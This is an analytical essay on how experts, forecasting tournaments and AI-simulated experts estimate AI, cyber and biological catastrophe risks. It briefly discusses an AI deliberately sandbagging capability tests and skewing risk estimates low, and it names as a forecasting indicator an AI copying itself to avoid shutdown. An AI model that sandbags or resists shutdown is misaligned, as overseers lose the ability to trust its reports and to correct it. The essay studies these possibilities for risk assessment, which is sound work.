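The team looked for signs of overconfidence by checking whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. But this measures how experts respond to disagreement, and as the team concedes, all of them might be far from the truth. An expert who was right could look overconfident if the other eight shared a mistake.

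### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a way to measure experts' accuracy and use it to weight their answers. In his classical model, experts answer the target questions that the study is about, along with seed questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

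These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organisers count how often the true answers fall into each interval, convert the counts to shares s, and measure the mismatch:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. A high score means the record is consistent with good calibration.

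Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, each answer ten seed questions:

| True answers that fall | Below the 5% value | From 5% to 50% | From 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if calibrated | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ana's mismatch is 0.044, so the test statistic is 20 × 0.044, or 0.89, and her calibration score is 0.83. Ben's mismatch is 0.75, which gives a statistic of 15 and a score of 0.0018. Six of the ten answers fell outside his 90% ranges, which would hardly ever happen to a calibrated expert.

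An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which measures how much the expert's distribution differs from a background distribution. The background is often uniform over a range that covers every expert's answers. If the expert's distribution gives interval i probability pᵢ and the background gives it rᵢ, the score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). The organisers average this over the questions.

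Suppose that a question has a background range of 0 to 100. Ana's three values are 20, 40 and 70, and Ben's are 30, 40 and 50. Ana's intervals cover 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the range, which gives a score of 0.39. Ben's cover 30%, 10%, 10% and 50%, which gives 1.15. If these are also their averages over all the questions, the weights are:

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
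| Ana | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 99.4% |
| Ben | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.0021 | 0.6% |

Calibration usually affects an expert's weight more than information does, because calibration scores can vary by several orders of magnitude, while information scores tend to be much closer together. Analysts also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts below it. With a minimum of 0.05, Ben would get no weight.

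The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' distributions for the target questions. If Ana's distribution implies a 20% chance that next year's losses exceed $10 billion and Ben's implies 2%, equal weighting gives 11% and performance weighting gives almost 20%.

The test had only ten questions, however, so two answers could have moved the combined estimate by nearly five percentage points. If one fewer answer had fallen below Ben's ranges and one fewer above them, his calibration score would have been 0.10, his weight 27%, and the combined estimate about 15%.

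### Does performance weighting work?

Choosing weights with one set of seed questions and then judging the weighted panel on the same set would be circular. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. When the same questions were used for both, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the studies. For a fairer test, they set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting then did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that strong would be about one in 1,000.

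The comparison scored panels by the product of calibration and information. On the questions held back, the performance-weighted panels gave about twice as much information as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. Performance weighting therefore scored higher overall because its ranges were narrower, even though they were less reliable. That trade-off may suit an engineer choosing the thickness of a pipe, but a modeller who wants to know the chance of an extreme loss has more reason to prefer the wider ranges, because a range that is too narrow leaves out that loss.

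Critics have also questioned the tests. In 2008 Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others and scored the panel on the missing question. He found no clear advantage for performance weighting. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it worst, and the panel is then scored on that question. Holding back more questions at a time reduces this problem, but they are still seed questions. The answers to target questions seldom become known, so we have little direct evidence that the weights improve estimates for them.

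There is better evidence that some experts really are more accurate than others. In 2021 Cooke and two colleagues analysed the answers of about 530 experts to 580 seed questions. They shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel, so that any differences between the shuffled experts came from chance. The real experts differed far more than the shuffled ones. Equal weighting therefore discards some information about who is reliable, even if that information is hard to extract from ten questions.

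### Seed questions for AI risk

Adding ten seed questions to the 50 estimates in SaferAI's study would have increased the work by a fifth, and finding an expert like Ben would have been worth the extra work. Finding suitable questions is harder, because they need answers that the experts can't look up and should require the same knowledge as the target questions.

Unpublished experiments are good candidates for testing experts. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions about cyber uplift studies before the results are known, and expect this to be perhaps the least noisy check available. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports research of this kind with human participants. Some complex hacking tasks that neither novices nor fairly technical users could do with 2025 chatbots became broadly accessible with publicly available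 AI agents. Before the results came out, organisers could have asked experts what share of novices would solve each task. That share is close to a risk model parameter such as the chance that an attacker completes a step. But RAND notes that testing only attacks leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders.

Experts could also forecast the benchmark scores of systems about to be released, or statistics from companies that track cyberattacks. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts many more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and threaten to publish it, once AI systems can solve every BountyBench task. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for companies that track attacks to notice. They also warn that AI capabilities and crime are changing together, so it would be hard to attribute a particular rise to one level of capability.

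Skill on seed questions may not carry over to catastrophes. Someone who knows how hard a hacking puzzle is may know nothing about how many criminals would want to cause $10 billion of damage. The seed questions also test the wrong part of the distribution. Cooke's test checks whether one answer in 20 falls above an expert's 95% value, while a catastrophe model may depend on the 99.9% value, which the truth should exceed only once in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that experts set their 99.9% values high enough would take about 3,000 independent questions, with no answer above those values.

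Organisers could at least test whether forecasting skill carries over between more similar tasks. They could score each expert's forecasts of benchmark results and of uplift studies, and see whether the same people do well on both. With only nine experts, the correlation would have to be about 0.67 or higher to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so this test would need a larger panel or several panels. If skill doesn't carry over from benchmarks to experiments with novices, it would be rash to assume that it carries over to disasters.

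Weighting also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest answers. The experts in Halstead and Righetti's worm survey, for example, appear as a group to have expected elite exploits later than they came. Giving more weight to the best of them would have helped only if someone on the panel had been about right. Seed questions can still reveal the shared error, and the organisers can then widen or shift the whole panel's estimates.

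### Estimating the steps or the total

Organisers must also decide whether to ask experts for each parameter of the risk model and calculate the total, or to ask for the total directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* took the direct approach with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

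Murray and colleagues acknowledge arguments both for asking experts about each step of an attack and for asking about the attack as a whole. A narrow question gives an expert fewer things to keep in mind, and separate answers show which step contributes most to the risk. But an expert who estimates whether a government hacking team will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such teams succeed, including by routes that a detailed chain would omit. Experts may also imagine different routes for different steps, so that the combined figure doesn't correspond to any attack that could happen.

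This disagreement came up again in 2026, when SaferAI presented its cyber models online. One critic guessed that experts would be more accurate if someone described an AI system to them in detail and asked how much damage it would do. An expert estimating the total can allow for the feedback between attack and defence, which SaferAI's risk models leave out. The critic was also unimpressed that experts agree more readily about narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the structure that the organisers chose, and the results won't show that disagreement.

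Jakub Krys, who replied for SaferAI, said that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and that people asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind. He cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 that a standard textbook gives as evidence for the detailed approach. But he conceded that the studies were old and might not apply to AI, and that combining the estimates could lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions.

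Other evidence from that period suggests that whether breaking an estimate into parts helps depends on the quantity. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong compared direct estimates of checkable quantities with estimates that people built up by multiplying components. Breaking the problem down improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but otherwise it often made the estimates worse. The yearly cost of AI-assisted crime is extreme and uncertain, which favours breaking it down. But the participants were estimating fixed facts, so the experiments couldn't test how well either method works when attackers and defenders react to each other.

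Krys would like to collect both direct and detailed estimates and use the direct ones to calibrate the detailed ones, but SaferAI has not had the time or money. A large gap between the two would reveal a problem but not show which estimate was wrong. The better argument for asking about steps is that experiments can test some of them, such as how often novices complete one stage of an attack. Because feedback is missing, it also makes sense to ask for the total and investigate when the two estimates disagree.

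### AI systems as simulated experts

Each of SaferAI's nine cyber models needs dozens of estimates at several levels of AI capability. The nine human experts made estimates for only one model, and SaferAI used AI-simulated experts for the other eight. It prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity specialists, and had each one analyse the benchmark task, propose an estimate, question its own confidence and give a final answer. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

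SaferAI first tested simulated experts in work by Quarks and colleagues, which Murray and colleagues summarise in the methodology paper. The simulated experts detected differences in difficulty between Cybench tasks from the task descriptions. Their estimates of uplift rose with the difficulty of the tasks an AI system could solve, and changed in sensible directions when the attackers or defenders became stronger. They also agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. Only the test of whether they could judge task difficulty compared them with known answers, which were the times taken by the fastest human teams.

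Human and simulated experts both estimated parameters for the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies the quantities together. If the number of attackers, the attacks per group and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, expected losses would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human figure. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

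The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. They sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task, even though their instructions said that an AI system able to solve it could solve all the easier ones. In two of the nine models, current AI appeared to reduce the total risk. The cyber report attributes this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, and partly to the shape of their ranges. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average. Part of the apparent reduction therefore came from the estimation method rather than from how useful AI is to criminals.

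Lorenz and Fritz (the latter also a co-author of the cyber report) ran a more demanding test with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer systems have since overtaken. They hid one result at a time from three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the AI agents. The hidden results serve as seed questions in Cooke's sense, and the panels' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.87 to 0.95.

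The questions were fairly easy, though. On BountyBench, guessing the average score for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79. The simulated experts reached about 0.82 when they saw only numbers without names, and above 0.92 with full descriptions. Filling a gap in a table of scores is also much easier than estimating how many criminal groups will use a new AI system. Correlation can't detect a consistent error either, since an estimator that always gave half the true value would have a correlation of 1.

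### Why agreement with humans is not accuracy

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated experts with two human panels that had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with AI help. GPT-5.1 differed from Panel A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from Panel B by at least 11.6 points on average. If Panel B was right, both GPT-5.1 and Panel A were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than Panel A, which gave higher estimates than Panel B.

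Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with humans only as supporting evidence, and Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Language models learn from the same reports and articles that human experts read, so they are likely to repeat errors common in that literature.

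Five simulated experts also provide much less evidence than five people, because they are all the same language model. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the five together provide only as much evidence as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent experts. Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that the personas add little. When they replaced the five specialists with five copies of one generic superforecaster, the average estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

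Asking AI systems to estimate the risk from AI is also circular. A language model that underrates what systems like itself can do for an attacker will underestimate the uplift in every scenario. SaferAI also used a language model to rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, with an expert checking some of the ranking, so one misunderstanding could affect both the scale and the estimates based on it. More worryingly, an AI system might deliberately perform badly on capability tests (sandbagging). If a similar system then supplied the risk estimates, it might make them too low for the same reason, and the two errors would reinforce each other. None of these studies reports evidence of this, but comparing the estimates with those of another AI system might not reveal it.

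Replacing the simulated experts with a newer language model also makes it hard to compare old and new risk estimates. If the estimated damage doubles after an upgrade, the modellers can't tell whether the risk has risen or the new model just gives higher estimates, unless they run both versions on the same evidence. Murray and colleagues excluded benchmarks that rely on an AI system to mark the answers for a similar reason, since changing the marker would make old and new scores impossible to compare.

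Simulated experts do have one clear advantage, which is that a language model can answer thousands of seed questions, while a human specialist might agree to answer 10 or 20. The model can also answer the same question again with one piece of evidence removed. Developers could therefore measure its calibration much more precisely than any human's, as long as the answers became known only after its training ended. Every new language model would need testing again, and the supply of suitable questions would soon become the main constraint.

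## What forecasting tournaments show about long-range risk estimates

An expert usually answers ten or twenty seed questions. A forecasting tournament can include many more because its organisers are prepared to wait for the answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament so far on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast events up to two years away and also estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, so the institute could later check whether the most accurate short-range forecasters were more or less worried about extinction than the others.

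About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields relevant to existential risk, such as AI. Clancy (2024) describes the stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts, and finally the merged groups read one another's forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts after each discussion.

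The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about later dates, it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

Rose Hadshar and the institute published the median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

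| AI risk by the end of | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 is 200 times as high. Yet waiting until 2030 will do almost nothing to settle the disagreement, because both groups put nearly all the risk later. If no AI catastrophe happens by then, that favours the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9999/0.9965, or about 1.003. If none happens by 2050, the factor is still below 1.05.

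Four months of debate barely narrowed the gap between participants' estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Those who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so a general outlook on danger may explain part of the disagreement.

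Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the stalemate puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future, where they won't soon be embarrassed by a wrong answer, but not for the near future. This pattern can also be explained without confirmation bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should expect fairly ordinary years first.

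Some participants later gave more mundane reasons. They had argued through written comments, waited a week or more for replies, and hardly known their teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom consider AI a leading threat to humanity. The gap between the two groups' estimates therefore partly reflects who agreed to take part.

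Wording can affect estimates even more than group membership does. In the institute's separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds put extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought tournament participants would be less susceptible, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 1,000.

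### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

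Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes these results to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would give every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero, so its success here suggests that the questions were a weak test of whether anyone can foresee a break with the past.

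AI was the main exception, because it progressed faster than either group expected. The table shows the probabilities the groups had given to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
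| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Rapid improvement in language models explains all four outcomes, so they are not independent. If they were, we could multiply the probabilities, and together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. At the other extreme, they amount to a single surprise, which favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

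The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, but only the AI specialists were closer to the truth. They may have understood their subject better, or they may have shared the climate specialists' enthusiasm for their own field and happened to be right.

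The correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-range risk was close to zero for every risk the institute looked at. With 169 forecasters, the margin of error on each correlation is about ±0.15, so a strong link is unlikely. A weak one could still exist, because 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly, and noise in that measure pulls the correlation towards zero.

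The tournament's final survey suggests that the superforecasters' mistake about AI progress explains only part of why their estimates of extinction risk were lower than the experts'. Hadshar and the institute report that when participants assumed AGI (roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If everyone had agreed that AGI was coming by 2070, the gap would have shrunk only from ninefold to sixfold.

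### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, attribute this to slow feedback and the difficulty of finding good proxies for long-run outcomes. Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. Participants give their own estimate of a risk, predict the estimates of the superforecasters and of the experts, and are scored on how close those predictions come.

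Asking people to predict a group's median forecast gives them a reason to work out the truth, if that median is usually close to it. Their predictions also show whether they understand those who disagree with them. A person who expects the superforecasters to say 5%, when they say 0.4%, has misjudged how persuasive her own side's arguments are.

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the group's median, can't detect an error that the whole group shares. If the real risk is 10% and the group's median is 0.4%, the person who predicts 0.4% gets the highest score. Forecasters also have little reason to state their own beliefs honestly, because their scores depend on what they say about others.

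In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. The median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all AI experts. It was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. These top groups contained only five experts and 16 superforecasters.

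Hadshar and the institute think these lower estimates might deserve more weight, since there is evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with short-range accuracy. They add that nobody has established a link with long-range accuracy. The superforecasters also scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them had discussed forecasts together before.

A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Since most participants gave low estimates, anyone who assumed the others shared their own low estimate would score well, even without special insight into AI. The association between high scores and low estimates is therefore weak evidence that the low estimates are right.

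### Looking for early indicators

Forecasters can also look for an event in the next few years that should change their estimates for 2100. They state the probability of that event and the risk of catastrophe with and without it. For example, a worried forecaster and a sceptic might consider whether, by 2030, an independent laboratory will show that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

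| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the laboratory shows this | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it does | 26% | 0.55% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it does not | 16% | 0.05% |
| Overall risk | 20% | 0.1% |

The worried forecaster expects her own estimate to stay at 20% on average, because 0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16% is 20%. She expects the sceptic's to rise to 0.4 × 0.55% + 0.6 × 0.05%, or 0.25%. The sceptic expects hers to fall to 0.1 × 26% + 0.9 × 16%, or 17%. He expects the gap of 19.9 percentage points to narrow by 3 points, while she expects it to narrow by only 0.15. If they agreed about the chance of the laboratory result, neither would expect the gap to narrow.

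Avital Morris and the institute found that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near-term events meant to foreshadow existential risks but disagreed strongly about the risks themselves. Many of the tournament's short-range questions were of little use for settling the argument about extinction, because events that both sides expect can't show which side is right.

A conditional tree extends the method to a series of events. Forecasters might estimate the chance of a laboratory demonstration by 2030, then the chance of a serious attack by 2040 with and without that demonstration, and finally the chance of catastrophe at the end of each branch. The institute's AI Conditional Trees project uses experts' forecasts to look for the branches that would reveal most about AI risk. Such a tree might give warning decades before 2100, but observing an early branch can't validate the tree's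 final probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, in April and May 2023 to search for useful indicators. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, which included 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

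At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, although many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement.

One of the best near-term questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous capabilities, such as being able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would take such a finding as real-world support for arguments they had so far found too theoretical. The concerned group would be reassured if several years of progress passed without one. But by the institute's measure, the answer to one of its top questions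 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

The questions that mattered most to each side were largely different. The concerned group's best indicators were about how well researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Questions about lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power mattered more to the sceptics. Common topics of debate, such as AI's economic effects in the next few years, would not have changed either side's estimates much. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. That indicator may reflect social pressure as much as evidence.

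The two groups mostly agreed that very capable AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause severe harm, such as a large fall in population or well-being, within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave a similar estimate of 30%.

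The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave more weight to such arguments and to cases where a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. Someone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory because there is no precedent, but the sceptics can fairly reply that most elaborate theories about the future turn out wrong. Scores on questions about 2030 would help show which approach works better over the next few years, but applying that result to 2100 requires assuming that the same approach will keep working.

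### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

Old long-range forecasts are hard to use as evidence. Open Philanthropy looked at past predictions and found that many were too vague to score, and that the data needed to check others were hard to find or no longer collected.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used better data. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also considered whether borders would change. The answers to all these questions were known by 2022.

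Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on borders, where specialists had no short-range advantage. The results are evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is not always hopeless, and they suggest that early accuracy can help predict later accuracy on the same subject.

Tetlock and colleagues chose questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well. They wanted events that had happened in at least 5% but fewer than 25% of cases over 25 years. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 is far below that range. A forecaster in 1997 could also learn from previous nuclear programmes which countries had the motive and the technology, but there are no comparable cases of advanced AI development from which to calculate a base rate.

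The study was also a minor part of a larger project. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, crude measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for forecasters to think. The result was also sensitive to near misses, which makes a single history weak evidence for judging forecasts of rare events. Specialists' advantage grew when the researchers scored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared when they scored them as if a nuclear war had occurred.

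Even skilled forecasters may have trouble extending a short-range estimate to a longer period. People who treat risk as a fixed trait of a country or a technology may give much the same figure for 5 years and 25, although risk accumulates over time. Organisers can check for this inconsistency without waiting for any outcomes. They can't use this check to find the right annual risk, though, because a forecaster can start with a badly wrong figure and still compound it correctly.

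No AGI forecasts have yet resolved that could test calibration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, describes this as one of the field's main weaknesses. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines to outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. For the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to adopt the technology, the median was 2116, down from 2164.

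Some of the 69-year difference between these dates comes from that extra requirement, but changing how a question is framed can by itself move estimates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as a year of rapid progress can. The review finds that forecasts from several methods have shifted towards earlier dates, and it treats this as a meaningful signal. But forecasts of when AGI might arrive provide little evidence about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

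### Where forecasts of biological risk met data

The institute's study of AI-enabled epidemics, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, links capability to harm more closely. The median expert estimated that the risk would be five times higher if AI could, among other things, match a top team of virologists. AI reached that level earlier than the experts had expected. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3, since superseded, scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

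That result tested the experts' forecast of AI progress, but not their estimate of its consequences. The fivefold increase depended on several capabilities, and a high score on written questions does not prove that a novice could do the laboratory work.

In 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus over eight weeks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

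| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With groups of roughly equal size, these percentages represent about five successes without language models and four with them. These counts are too small to show whether the models helped slightly, but they are strong evidence against the 27% forecast. The 12% forecast for the internet-only group fits the results better, because a true success rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

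So forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in answering questions and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. The written test alone might have led an analyst to raise the estimate of epidemic risk, and the trial alone might have led them to lower it. The superforecasters had done worse than the experts on AI benchmarks, but their forecasts of the trial were the most accurate and the virologists' were the least. Parry and colleagues caution that the samples were small and that one trial can't establish which kind of expertise is better.

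They also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimates, 30 keeping them the same and nine raising them. The 15 people who had forecast the trial best went from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without. They evidently considered the trial relevant to epidemic risk, but it tested only some of the steps that lead to an outbreak.

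In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, and a 4% chance by 2100. The median expert gave 1.22% and 10.25%. Clancy converted the tournament's forecasts into annual risks from future biotechnology and found that the experts' figures implied 20 times as many expected deaths as the superforecasters' and 140 times the risk of extinction. The two groups therefore disagree most about the most extreme outcomes, for which there is the least evidence.

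Recorded biological attacks are consistent with either group's estimates and do little to settle this disagreement. None has killed anywhere near 1% of humanity, and the anthrax letters of 2001, one of the best-known cases, killed five people. If no attack kills 1% of humanity by the end of 2030, that will favour the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of about 1.01. Small attacks, however many there are, cannot show how many people an engineered virus would kill.

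Natural pandemics provide a slightly better test. The superforecasters' median probability that a non-engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 3.62%, or about 0.05% a year. The experts' median was 8.14%, or about 0.11% a year. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one such pandemic in a century would be only 5% by the superforecasters' figure and 10% by the experts'. By most estimates, the 1918 influenza killed more than 1% of humanity. Modern medicine may justify lower rates than in 1918, but both groups were relying on an improvement that a single century of data can't confirm.

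Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He calls the tournament's forecasts the best available and thinks anyone who rejects them should explain why. That is a reasonable way to choose a starting point when a decision can't wait, but his conclusions depend heavily on which group he chooses. In one version of his calculation, the experts' extinction estimates would make it wrong to speed up science if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' estimates, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that.

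### How much a good short-range record is worth

A good forecasting record is evidence of some useful habits. Superforecasters and experts beat the public by a wide margin, and there is little reason to trust people about 2100 if they can't forecast next year's events. It makes sense to use forecasters with good records for questions like those they have already answered, such as whether a ransomware group will adopt a new tool within two years, because organisers can soon see their mistakes and correct for them.

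The evidence so far doesn't support trusting tournament forecasters' estimates of extinction risk. Two groups with nearly equal short-range accuracy gave extinction estimates that differed by a factor of eight, so at least one group was far off despite its good short-range record. Within the tournament, the more accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower risk estimates. The 25-year study found lasting skill on only one of two subjects, and only for events with probabilities thousands of times higher than the 0.0001% that superforecasters gave for extinction by 2030. Tournaments also can't score estimates of such tiny probabilities in any reasonable time.

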